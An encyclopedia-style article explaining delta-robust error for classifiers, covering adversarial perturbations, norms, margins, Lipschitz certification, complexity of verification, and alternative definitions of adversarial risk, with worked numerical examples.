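# Delta-robust error: adversarial margins of threshold functions and other classifiers

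## Classifiers, threshold functions and small changes to the input

In machine learning, delta-robust error measures how often a classifier makes mistakes when an adversary can first move each input by up to a fixed distance, delta. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into categories, such as a spam filter or a program that reads handwritten digits. Its ordinary error rate counts only its mistakes on unchanged inputs. Delta-robust error also counts inputs that the classifier gets right but would get wrong after some change of size at most delta. Much of what people can prove about delta-robust error comes from geometry and computational complexity theory.

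### Scores and signs

A binary classifier takes a point x in n-dimensional space and outputs one of two labels, +1 or -1. Listing the brightness of an image's pixels in order turns the image into such a point, so a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with n = 784 coordinates. The classifiers considered here compute a real number g(x), the score, and then output its sign, sgn(g(x)), where sgn(t) is +1 if t is at least 0 and -1 otherwise. A classifier of this form is a threshold function, and the points where g(x) = 0 make up its decision boundary.

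Putting 0 on the positive side is a convention. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses this convention in defining delta-robust error, while *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits* (2018) sets sgn(0) = -1. The difference rarely matters because the boundary of a polynomial score has zero volume unless the polynomial is constantly zero, so a point from a smoothly spread distribution lands on it with probability 0. But data that take only finitely many values, like digital pixels, can land exactly on the boundary.

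The simplest scores are linear, g(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of n weights, b is a constant, and w·x means w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A classifier that thresholds a linear score is called a linear threshold function, or halfspace. In the plane, for example, the score x₁ + x₂ - 1 has the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its boundary. The point (1, 1) has score 1 and gets the label +1, while the origin has score -1 and gets the label -1. In n dimensions the boundary is a hyperplane, with one label on each side.

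If g is a polynomial, the classifier is a polynomial threshold function, or PTF. *Average sensitivity and noise sensitivity of polynomial threshold functions* (Diakonikolas, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2009) defines a degree-d PTF as the sign of a degree-d polynomial with real coefficients, so the degree-1 PTFs are the halfspaces. With the quadratic score 1 - x₁² - x₂², the classifier outputs +1 on and inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin and -1 outside it, and no straight line separates the plane that way. The region with a given label can also be in more than one piece. For example, the score x₁x₂ is positive in two opposite quadrants and negative in the other two.

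A standard trick reduces the quadratic case to the linear one by mapping x to a new point with coordinates x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Any quadratic score in the plane then becomes a linear score in five dimensions. This works well for many purposes, but the mapping does not preserve distance. It turns a small square around x into a curved patch, and an adversary who can move x only within the square can reach only that patch. Much of the extra difficulty of quadratic classifiers comes from this restriction to a curved patch.

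The score also isn't a distance to the boundary, because multiplying g by 100 multiplies every score by 100 without changing the classifier or its boundary.

### Labelled points and standard error

To say how often a classifier errs, one needs an account of which points turn up. The usual device is a probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), where x is a point and y, either +1 or -1, is its correct label. For a machine that sorts 3s from 7s, drawing from D means picking at random one of the images the machine will meet, together with the digit its writer meant. The 0/1 loss is 1 if the classifier's label differs from y and 0 if they agree. The standard error is the average of this loss over D, and since the loss takes no values besides 0 and 1, that average is simply a probability:

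standard error = Pr[sgn(g(x)) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D.

In practice, nobody knows D exactly, so experimenters estimate the standard error by the fraction of mistakes on a sample not used in training. The definition allows the same x to occur with different labels y. For example, two people can produce the same ambiguous scrawl, one meaning 3 and the other 7, in which case no classifier has a standard error of zero.

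Standard error depends only on a classifier's outputs at points that D produces, so two classifiers with the same standard error can respond differently to small changes in the input. For example, if D produces (2, 0) with label +1 and (-2, 0) with label -1, each with probability 1/2, then sgn(x₁) and sgn(x₁ - 1.99) both have standard error 0. If the first point moves 0.02 to the left, to (1.98, 0), sgn(x₁) still outputs +1, but sgn(x₁ - 1.99) outputs -1.

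### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation z is a change to the input x, so the classifier receives x + z instead of x. A norm measures the size of z, and most of the literature uses one of three norms.

| Norm | Size of z | Size of (3, -4) | Ball in the plane | Ball in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | sum of the absolute values of the coordinates | 7 | square standing on a corner | octahedron |
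| l2 | square root of the sum of their squares | 5 | disc | solid sphere |
| l-infinity | largest absolute value among them | 4 | square with upright sides | cube |

The ball of radius delta around x is the set of all points x + z where z has size at most delta, and it contains every point the adversary can reach. Under the l-infinity norm, the adversary may change every coordinate by up to delta, while under the l1 norm the absolute changes to all coordinates must sum to at most delta.

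In the plane the three balls look much alike. In high dimension they do not, and the corners of the cube are the reason. Let z = (delta, delta, …, delta). Its l-infinity size is delta, but its l2 size is

√(delta² + … + delta²) = √(n·delta²) = delta·√n.

No point of the cube is further from the center than a corner, because none of the n squares under the root can exceed delta². The corner is 1.41 times delta away for n = 2 and 28 times delta away for the 784-pixel image. An adversary who may alter each pixel by 0.1 (with brightness from 0 to 1) can therefore move the image an l2 distance of up to 2.8. The l2 ball of radius delta, by contrast, fits inside the l-infinity ball of the same radius. A claim such as "robust at delta = 0.1" therefore means little unless the norm is given, and it is far stronger in the l-infinity norm than in the l2 norm.

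*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for using the l-infinity norm for images on the basis of their limited precision. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a change that stays below this limit in every pixel. This argument covers only very small radii, and experiments often use much larger ones. Also, none of the three norms tracks what people notice, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can be a large change in all of them.

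### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that a network labels correctly and a second picture that looks identical to a human but that the network labels as something else. Researchers had already noted by 2004 that spammers could get past linear filters by adding innocuous words. Evasion became a subject of study after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the deep networks then setting records in image recognition failed under changes too small to see. They used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest l2 change that would alter a network's label, and found one for every sample they tried. The altered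 images often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different architecture or different training data.

Random noise of the same size lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion on 784-pixel digits as the l2 distance divided by 28 (√784). Adversarial changes with a distortion of about 0.06, or an l2 distance of about 1.7, brought accuracy down to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, or an l2 distance of about 28, left accuracy at 51%, although the digits were hard to read.

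Small changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in a linear score. Suppose that all n weights have the same magnitude m, and that each coordinate may change by delta. If every change takes the sign of its weight, the score moves by delta·m·n. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only about delta·m·√n. At n = 784 the deliberate change moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one, and the ratio grows with the dimension. Goodfellow and colleagues used the calculation for deliberate changes to argue that adversarial examples don't require a highly nonlinear model. They demonstrated this with a halfspace, a logistic regression model that told 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rose to 99%. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is visible,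 but these images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

An older way of studying small changes is to measure a classifier's noise sensitivity, the probability that a random perturbation flips its label. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for polynomial threshold functions (PTFs) of any fixed degree on Gaussian inputs, this probability goes to zero as the noise rate does, with a bound that does not depend on the dimension. This is reassuring about sensor noise, but it gives no comparable guarantee for delta-robust error, where an adversary picks the direction of the change.

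### Finding a counterexample and proving there is none

Given a classifier, a point x and a radius delta, a successful attack finds a point within distance delta of x that gets a different label from x. A certificate is a proof that no such point exists. Awasthi and colleagues ask when an algorithm can produce one or the other with a guarantee and in reasonable time.

"Reasonable time" means polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the length of its input. For n = 784, n² is about 600,000, and a computer can take that many steps almost instantly. The l-infinity ball around the same image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, a number with 237 digits, which is too many for any computer to check. With a curved score, checking every corner might still miss a counterexample, since the only ones may lie inside the cube. Whether a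 faster method exists depends on the kind of score. With a linear score, the signs of the weights identify the worst corner, so both tasks are easy.

For harder scores, complexity theory starts from the fact that a counterexample is easy to check once it has been found. Anyone can run the classifier on x and on the new point and compare the labels. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a given logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Such a setting is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very hard to find.

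A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. To prove that finding counterexamples is NP-hard for some class of classifiers, researchers usually give a polynomial-time procedure that turns any formula into a classifier, a point and a radius, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A polynomial-time attack that found a counterexample whenever one existed would then solve satisfiability, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability exists, but nobody has proved it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

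When a problem asks whether no counterexample exists, the answer "no" has short evidence, namely a counterexample. Problems of this sort form the class coNP. The hardest of them, those into which every other problem in coNP can be quickly translated, are called coNP-complete. Certification is coNP-complete for neural networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) describes the standard argument for membership in coNP. One guesses which units are active and which requirement fails, then checks whether some input fits the guess by solving a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve in polynomial time.

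The two questions are equally hard for an algorithm that always answers correctly, since it can answer one by reversing its answer to the other. They differ in what can be proved to someone else. Proving that x has no counterexample requires accounting for every point in the ball, and there is no obvious short way to write that down. If NP and coNP are different classes, as is widely believed but unproved, then for any coNP-complete certification problem, every proof system leaves some robust points without a short, quickly checkable proof that they are robust.

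These results concern the worst case. NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer for every classifier in the class, every point and every radius. A particular network may still be easy to certify at most of the points that matter. NP-hardness also does not apply to a method that may answer "undecided".

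## The definition of delta-robust error and its link to the margin

Awasthi and colleagues measure perturbations in the l-infinity norm. Their Definition 3.1 sets

delta-robust error of f = E[ sup ℓ(f(x + z), y) ],

where E is the average over labelled points (x, y) drawn from D, the sup runs over every z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ delta, and ℓ is the 0/1 loss. Sup is short for supremum, the least upper bound of a set of numbers. Since the loss is always 0 or 1, the supremum here is just the largest loss that occurs.

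The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one labelled point, the supremum is 1 if even a single z in the ball causes a mistake, and 0 if none does. A point with one bad spot in its ball therefore counts as much as a point whose whole ball gets the wrong label. As with the standard error, the average is a probability:

delta-robust error = Pr[some z with ‖z‖∞ ≤ delta has f(x + z) ≠ y].

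The supremum is inside the average, so the adversary sees x and y before picking z and can pick a different z for each input. An adversary who had to use the same z for every input could do much less damage. For example, suppose the classifier is sgn(x), the points 0.1 (label +1) and -0.1 (label -1) are equally likely, and delta is 0.2. Pushing each point across zero misclassifies both, so the delta-robust error is 1. A single shift applied to both points moves them in the same direction and misclassifies at most one, so the error is at most 1/2.

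Two other details affect the robust error. Awasthi and colleagues let x + z be any point in n-dimensional space, while experiments on images usually keep every pixel between 0 and 1, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do in *Adversarial Frontiers*. That restriction gives the adversary fewer options, so it can lower the robust error but never raise it. The definition also compares the classifier's prediction at every perturbed point with y, the label of the original point. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the true label may change within the ball, and other definitions treat this differently.

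### The test as an optimisation problem

For a threshold function sgn(g(x)) with a continuous score, checking a point means finding the most damaging score in its ball. The ball is closed and bounded, so g has a smallest and a largest value on it, and the test becomes:

- a point with label +1 passes if the minimum of g over the ball is at least 0;
- a point with label -1 passes if the maximum of g over the ball is below 0.

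"At least" in one line and "below" in the other come from the convention sgn(0) = +1.

The quadratic score g(x) = 1 - x₁² - x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle, shows how this works. Take the point (0.5, 0) with label +1. The lowest score in the square of radius delta around it is at the corners furthest from the origin, (0.5 + delta, ±delta), where

g = 1 - (0.5 + delta)² - delta² = 0.75 - delta - 2·delta².

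This value is 0.27 at delta = 0.3, so the point passes, and -0.25 at delta = 0.5, so it fails. It reaches 0 at delta ≈ 0.411, the largest radius at which the point passes. In the l2 norm that radius would be 0.5, the straight-line distance to the circle.

One problem is to find the worst score within a fixed radius of a point, and another is to find the distance from the point at which the label first changes. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) set up both in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* and connect them through the continuity of the scores. A method that solves the first problem exactly can also find the distance by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. If the distance is known to lie between 0 and 1, twenty tests locate it to within a millionth.

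### Robust error as the distribution of margins

At delta = 0, the ball contains only x, so the delta-robust error equals the standard error. At any larger radius, the adversary can still choose z = 0, so every ordinary mistake still counts and the delta-robust error is at least the standard error. A larger ball contains every smaller ball around the same point, so a point that fails at one radius fails at all larger radii, and the delta-robust error never decreases as delta grows.

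The margin, rho, of a labelled point (x, y) is the distance from x to the nearest point that the classifier does not label y. If there is no nearest such point, rho is the infimum of the distances from x to such points. A point that the classifier mislabels has margin 0, however far it is from the decision boundary. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) likewise defines the margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier's label wrong.

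Suppose that rho < delta. Then some point at a distance of less than delta from x gets the wrong label. This point is in the ball, so (x, y) fails. Now suppose instead that (x, y) fails. Then some point at a distance of at most delta gets the wrong label, so rho ≤ delta. Together the two steps give

Pr[rho < delta] ≤ delta-robust error ≤ Pr[rho ≤ delta].

The outer two probabilities differ by Pr[rho = delta], so all three quantities are equal when that probability is zero. It exceeds 1% at fewer than 100 values of delta. Except at radii where it is positive, the curve of robust error against delta is the cumulative distribution of the margins. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting this curve, which they call the robustness curve, instead of reporting the error at a single radius.

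What happens at a tie depends on the label. Suppose that g is continuous and that rho is positive. For a point with label -1, the wrongly labelled region is where g ≥ 0. This region includes its own boundary, so there is a wrongly labelled point at a distance of exactly rho, and the original point fails at delta = rho. For a point with label +1, the wrongly labelled region is where g < 0. If the ball of radius rho contained a point with g < 0, continuity would make g negative at slightly closer points too, and the margin would be smaller than rho. So the point passes at delta = rho, as (0.5, 0) does when the corner of its square just reaches the circle. For delta above 0, therefore,

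delta-robust error = Pr[rho < delta] + Pr[rho = delta and y = -1].

Other conventions remove this asymmetry. Ding and colleagues count a tied score as a mistake whatever the label, which makes the robust error equal to Pr[rho ≤ delta]. An open ball, which excludes points at distance exactly delta, makes it equal to Pr[rho < delta]. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) places the closed-ball version between an open and a closed set in much the same way.

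For very irregular classifiers, it isn't obvious that the probability in the definition exists. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that a supremum over uncountably many perturbations can fail to be measurable even when the loss is measurable for each one. According to *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022), this happens for some sets at every positive radius in two or more dimensions, but the supremum is still universally measurable, a weaker property that is enough to define the average. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) notes that the problem doesn't arise with open balls. It doesn't arise for continuous scores either, because the failing +1 points then form an open set and the failing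 -1 points form a closed one.

### A sample of five points

Take the classifier sgn(x) on the number line and five labelled points.

| Point x | Label y | Classifier's label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1 | +1 | 2.0 |
| -1.1 | -1 | -1 | 1.1 |
| 0.4 | +1 | +1 | 0.4 |
| -0.1 | -1 | -1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | -1 | +1 | 0 |

If each point has probability 1/5, the standard error is 1/5, because only the point at 0.7 is mislabelled. At delta = 0.5, the points with margins 0.4 and 0.1 also fail, so the robust error is 3/5. At delta = 1.5, the point with margin 1.1 also fails and the robust error is 4/5, and for delta above 2.0 the robust error is 1.

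An adversary with a radius of 1.5 could move the point at 0.7 to the negative side, where the classifier would label it correctly. The point still counts as an error, because the adversary can also leave it where it is.

This sample also has ties. At delta = 0.4, a perturbation can move the point at 0.4 to 0 but no further. The classifier labels 0 as +1, so the point is still classified correctly and the robust error is 2/5. At delta = 1.1, a perturbation can also move the point at -1.1 to 0. That point's label is -1, so it is misclassified there and the robust error is 4/5.

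The area between the curve and the horizontal line at height 1 equals the average margin, which is (2.0 + 1.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0)/5 = 0.72 here. The average can be high even when many points are fragile, because one huge margin can offset many small ones. The training method of Ding and colleagues is designed to increase the margins of correctly labelled points, but only up to a cap, so raising a margin beyond the cap does not improve the training objective.

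The curves of two classifiers can cross, in which case their ranking depends on the radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove this with an example of two classifiers that both separate the data perfectly. At some radius one has a robust error of 0.5 and the other 0, but at twice that radius the first still has 0.5 and the other has 1. They also compared networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. At an l-infinity radius of 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had a measured robust error of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a "robust loss". At 8/255 the figures were 92% and 73%. These measurements come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, so they don't strictly establish the order of the true errors.

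Scionis and colleagues found the same instability on a larger scale. Nearly every model changed rank when they moved the radius away from the reference value used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Under the l2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places.

The shape of the curve can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues placed points at an l2 distance of exactly 1 from the parabola x₂ = x₁², the boundary of the quadratic classifier sgn(x₁² - x₂). The l2 curve jumps from 0 to 1 at a single radius. The l1 and l-infinity curves for the same points rise in several steps because the points' distances from the parabola vary in those norms.

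### From a score margin to a distance

The margin is usually hard to compute, while the score margin, y·g(x), takes one evaluation of the classifier. The score margin is not a substitute for the margin, however, because multiplying g by 10 multiplies every score margin by 10 but does not change the robust error curve.

Even when the scale of g is fixed, a point with a larger score margin can be closer to the boundary. Let g(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and g(x) = 10x for x < 0. The classifier is still sgn(x). The point 1, with label +1, has score margin 1 and margin 1. The point -0.5, with label -1, has a larger score margin, 5, but a smaller margin, 0.5.

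A score margin does give information about distance if there is a limit on how fast the score can change. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if |g(u) - g(v)| ≤ L·‖u - v‖ for all points u and v. Suppose that x has a positive score margin and that x + z gets the wrong label. Then y·g(x + z) ≤ 0, and therefore

y·g(x) ≤ y·g(x) - y·g(x + z) ≤ |g(x) - g(x + z)| ≤ L·‖z‖.

So ‖z‖ is at least y·g(x)/L. This holds for every z that produces a wrong label, which gives

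rho ≥ y·g(x)/L.

Multiplying g by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the bound doesn't change. If the classifier mislabels x, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the bound says nothing. If y·g(x) > L·delta, the bound is a certificate for x at radius delta, and averaging over D gives an upper bound on the robust error:

delta-robust error ≤ Pr[y·g(x) ≤ L·delta].

For the score with slopes 1 and 10, the constant L is 10. The lower bound on the margin at -0.5 is 5/10 = 0.5, which is exact, but at 1 it is 1/10, while the true margin is 1. On the five-point sample at delta = 0.15, L·delta is 1.5, and the three points at 0.4, -0.1 and 0.7 have score margins of at most 1.5. The upper bound on the robust error is therefore 3/5, while the true value is 2/5, because the bound counts the point at 0.4 even though its margin of 0.4 exceeds delta.

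The constant L depends on the norm, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines it for each choice of norms. For a differentiable score and l-infinity perturbations, L is the largest l1 norm of the gradient, because l1 is the dual norm of l-infinity. If g(x) is the sum of 784 pixel values, every entry of the gradient is 1, so L is 28 for l2 perturbations and 784 for l-infinity ones. A score margin of 7.84 then guarantees an l2 distance of 0.28 but an l-infinity distance of only 0.01.

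Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a neural network's layers gives a valid L, but often one that is far too large. For example, suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse. Each has constant 2 in the l2 norm, so the product is 4, but together they leave every point unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Errors in the individual constants multiply too. Luo and colleagues show that the constant of the sigmoid, a common S-shaped activation function, is 1/4, not 1 as earlier work reported. In a network with three sigmoid layers, this correction makes L 64 times smaller and the guaranteed distance 64 times larger.

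Some scores have no Lipschitz constant that works everywhere. The gradient of 1 - x₁² - x₂² grows without limit away from the origin. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, get around this by bounding the gradient only within some radius R of x. If L(R) is the local constant, then

rho ≥ min(R, y·g(x)/L(R)),

and one can choose whichever R gives the best bound. The minimum is needed because the local constant tells us nothing about points further away than R. For the point (0.5, 0) and l-infinity perturbations, the score is 0.75 and L(R) is 2·(0.5 + 2R) = 1 + 4R. The best choice is the R at which R = 0.75/(1 + 4R), which is about 0.326. The true margin is 0.411, so the method certifies about four fifths of it.

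Hein and Andriushchenko state their theorem for differentiable scores with any number of classes, using the difference between two class scores in place of g. Their bound is exact for linear scores. In their experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones, so the guaranteed distances could be up to 8 times larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives the same kind of bound assuming only Lipschitz continuity, so it also covers ReLU networks, whose scores are not differentiable everywhere.

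In trained networks, the two margins may still rank points similarly. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, on networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Their score margin was the gap between the two highest class scores, and they used an attack to estimate the distance to a label change. Rank correlations reached 0.86 (1 means identical rankings) but were much weaker for two networks. They also proved that a cutoff on the score margin can perfectly separate robust from non-robust points at every radius only if the two rankings agree completely. A Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this agreement, since the score with slopes 1 and 10 has one but ranks the points 1 and -0.5 in the wrong order.

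### One point, a sample and a distribution

A classifier either is or is not robust at a given labelled point and radius. The empirical robust error is the fraction of points in a given sample where it is not robust, and the robust error on the distribution is the probability that it is not robust at a new labelled point. Experimenters often report the empirical figure as robust accuracy, which is 1 minus the empirical robust error. A user who knows that the empirical robust error is 10% still doesn't know whether the classifier is robust at a particular new image. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that checking this normally requires another attack or a formal verification for each new image, which can be too slow in practice.

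The gap between the empirical robust error and the true robust error of the distribution depends on whether the sample influenced the choice of classifier. If it didn't, each sampled point is an independent trial that passes or fails. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of such trials, then guarantees that the empirical robust error on 10,000 points is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with probability at least 95%, regardless of the input's dimension.

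If the classifier was fitted to the sample, its errors there may be unrepresentatively low. Awasthi and colleagues give a bound that holds for all degree-d polynomial threshold functions (PTFs) at once. With probability at least 1 - η, the empirical and true robust errors of every classifier in the class differ by at most

2√(2Δ·log m / m) + √(log(1/η) / (2m)),

where m is the sample size and Δ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For halfspaces on 784-pixel images Δ is 785. With natural logarithms and η = 0.05, the bound is about 2.4 for m = 10,000, which is useless for a difference that can't exceed 1. At a million points it is about 0.30. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual gap may be much smaller, but it explains why experimenters measure robust error on data they kept out of training.

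All of this assumes that we can tell whether each sampled point passes. An attack finds some wrongly labelled point, and the distance to it is an upper bound on the margin. The fraction of points on which an attack succeeds is therefore a lower bound on the empirical robust error, and the fraction without a certificate is an upper bound. A larger sample reduces the sampling error but does not narrow the gap between these bounds.

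Agreement between two attacks is only limited evidence that the gap is small. Ngnawé and colleagues counted the correctly labelled test images with an estimated margin above 8/255 and compared the result with the robust accuracy measured at that radius by AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. On average, the two differed by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The link between margins and robust error predicts this agreement, but both figures come from attacks, which could miss the same adversarial examples.

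## Which label the perturbed point is compared with

Delta-robust error compares the classifier's output at a perturbed point with y, the correct label of the original point. Other definitions compare it with something else, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* notes that researchers have not agreed on one. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by the label that f(x') must differ from, where f is the classifier and x' is a point within distance delta of x. They assume a true labelling function c, which gives every possible input, perturbed or not, one correct label. An input x then fails if its ball contains an x' with

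- f(x') ≠ c(x), under the corrupted-instance definition;
- f(x') ≠ f(x), under the prediction-change definition;
- f(x') ≠ c(x'), under the error-region definition.

Delta-robust error uses the corrupted-instance condition, with y in place of c(x). It treats x' as a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still recover the original's label. The error-region definition treats x' as a separate input with its own correct label, and the adversary succeeds by moving x to a point that f misclassifies. The prediction-change definition doesn't use correct labels.

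*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance condition "constant in the ball", because f must output the single label c(x) throughout the ball. It calls the error-region condition "exact in the ball", because f must match c at every point of the ball. For l2 perturbations, *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses the term "boundary volume" for the probability that a random point fails under prediction change.

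Boundary volume depends heavily on the type of classifier. Suppose the coordinates of x are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The halfspace sgn(x₁) has a boundary volume of 8% at radius 0.1, the probability that x₁ lies between -0.1 and 0.1. Lange and Vasilyan contrast halfspaces with the polynomial threshold function sgn(x₁x₂…xₖ), whose boundary is made of k hyperplanes. With k = 100, more than 99.9% of points lie within 0.1 of at least one of them.

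Boundary volume and delta-robust error are closely related. If f labels x correctly, then f(x) = y, and the conditions f(x') ≠ f(x) and f(x') ≠ y are the same. Points that f mislabels always count towards the delta-robust error. The failing points are therefore those points plus the ones within delta of a point that f labels differently, which gives

max(standard error, boundary volume) ≤ delta-robust error ≤ standard error + boundary volume.

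Lange and Vasilyan state the upper bound, and they look for classifiers that keep both of its terms small.

### Three classifiers under three definitions

Let x be uniformly distributed between -1 and 1, let the true label be sgn(x), and let delta be 0.1.

| Classifier | Standard error | Prediction change (boundary volume) | Corrupted instance (delta-robust error) | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
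| sgn(x), the truth | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| always +1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| sgn(x - 0.3) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The constant classifier has a perfect boundary volume of 0 but is wrong half the time, so a low boundary volume doesn't make a classifier good unless its standard error is also low. The constant classifier's delta-robust error equals its standard error. Its error-region figure is higher because an adversary can push points between 0 and 0.1, which the classifier labels correctly, to the negative side, where it is wrong.

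Prediction change also does not count a mislabelled point as an error if f gives all its neighbours the same wrong label. For example, the classifier sgn(x - 0.3) outputs -1 everywhere within 0.1 of the point 0.15, where the correct label is +1. The point passes under prediction change but fails under both of the other definitions.

The truth itself necessarily has an error-region figure of 0, but its delta-robust error is 0.10. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) shows that a constant classifier can even have a lower delta-robust error than the truth when inputs are made of random bits and delta is the number of bits the adversary may flip. Suppose the true label is +1 exactly when three particular bits are all 1. A single flip changes the label if all three are 1 or if exactly one of them is 0. These cases have a total probability of 4/8, so the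 truth has a delta-robust error of 1/2 at delta = 1. A classifier that always outputs -1 is wrong only when all three bits are 1, and since its output never changes, its delta-robust error is 1/8. For a parity function, where the label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, the delta-robust error is 1 for the truth and 1/2 for a constant classifier.

In a more extreme case, the inputs must stay between -1 and 1 and delta is 2, so the ball around every point covers the whole input space. Every classifier that uses both labels then has a boundary volume and a delta-robust error that both equal 1. The constant classifier that outputs the more common label has the lowest delta-robust error. Under the error-region definition, the truth still has an error of 0, but a classifier that is wrong at even one point has an error of 1.

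Diochnos and colleagues derived formulas for all three quantities for conjunctions, which are rules that output +1 when every bit in some list is 1. (A conjunction of k bits is a halfspace, since it tests whether their sum is at least k.) The three quantities can differ greatly for the same classifier. Suppose the true rule requires the first 4 bits to be 1, while the classifier requires the first 20 to be 1. On random bits, the classifier errs about 6% of the time. If the adversary may flip 5 bits, the boundary volume is 2% and the delta-robust error is 8%, but the error-region figure is 100%, because the adversary can make the classifier err from any input by setting the first 4 bits to 1 and, if necessary, one of the next 16 to 0. Such classifiers occur in practice because Find-S, a standard learning algorithm, starts by requiring every bit to be 1 and drops a requirement only when a training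 example contradicts it.

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that a successful x' is misclassified. Gourdeau and her colleagues also prefer it. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses this definition to prove limits on robustness for a wide range of distributions.

The error-region version has the drawback of requiring correct labels for points nobody has labelled. Evaluating delta-robust error at x requires only f and the label of x, but the error-region version also requires c throughout the ball, for instance from an expert who will label any point on request. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that even such an expert may not be enough. If the points have rational coordinates, a point-by-point search of the ball will eventually find a disagreement between f and c if there is one, but it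 can never establish that there is none.

A learner who sees only random labelled examples can do even worse. Gourdeau and colleagues describe data in which the first two bits are always equal and the true label is a copy of one of them. The rules "copy bit 1" and "copy bit 2" fit any sample equally well, and both have a standard error of 0. But if the adversary flips one of the two bits, the rules disagree. If the true rule is chosen by a coin toss, every learner has an expected error-region figure of at least 1/2, however much data it has, because the two bits never differ in any example.

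### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two assumptions that remove the differences between the three definitions. Truth proximity means c is constant on the ball around x, so c(x') = c(x) and the corrupted-instance and error-region conditions are the same. Initial correctness means f(x) = c(x), which makes the corrupted-instance and prediction-change conditions the same. If both assumptions hold at every x that can occur, all three definitions agree.

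If the assumptions hold for most points, the definitions nearly agree. The delta-robust error and the error-region figure can differ only because of points near the boundary of c, so the gap between them is at most the boundary volume of c. The gap between the delta-robust error and the boundary volume of f is at most the standard error of f. In the table, sgn(x - 0.3) has gaps of 0.05 and 0.10, and the limits are 0.10 and 0.15. In the example with 20 bits, 5 flips can change the true label of any input, so the boundary volume of c is 1 and the first limit holds trivially.

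*A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) has a similar result for random perturbations. It defines robustness separately from accuracy and connects the two by adding the failure rates. If a classifier is 95% accurate, 3% of perturbations change its output, and 1% change the true label, then it is at least 91% accurate on perturbed inputs.

Whether truth proximity holds for real data depends on the data and on delta. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) assumes that it holds for images and voice, so that small perturbations don't change the correct answer. Gourdeau thinks it generally holds for CIFAR-10, where boats and dogs look very different, but she shows handwritten 3s that someone could easily turn into 8s. Her evidence is a few illustrative pictures, which don't measure how far apart the classes are.

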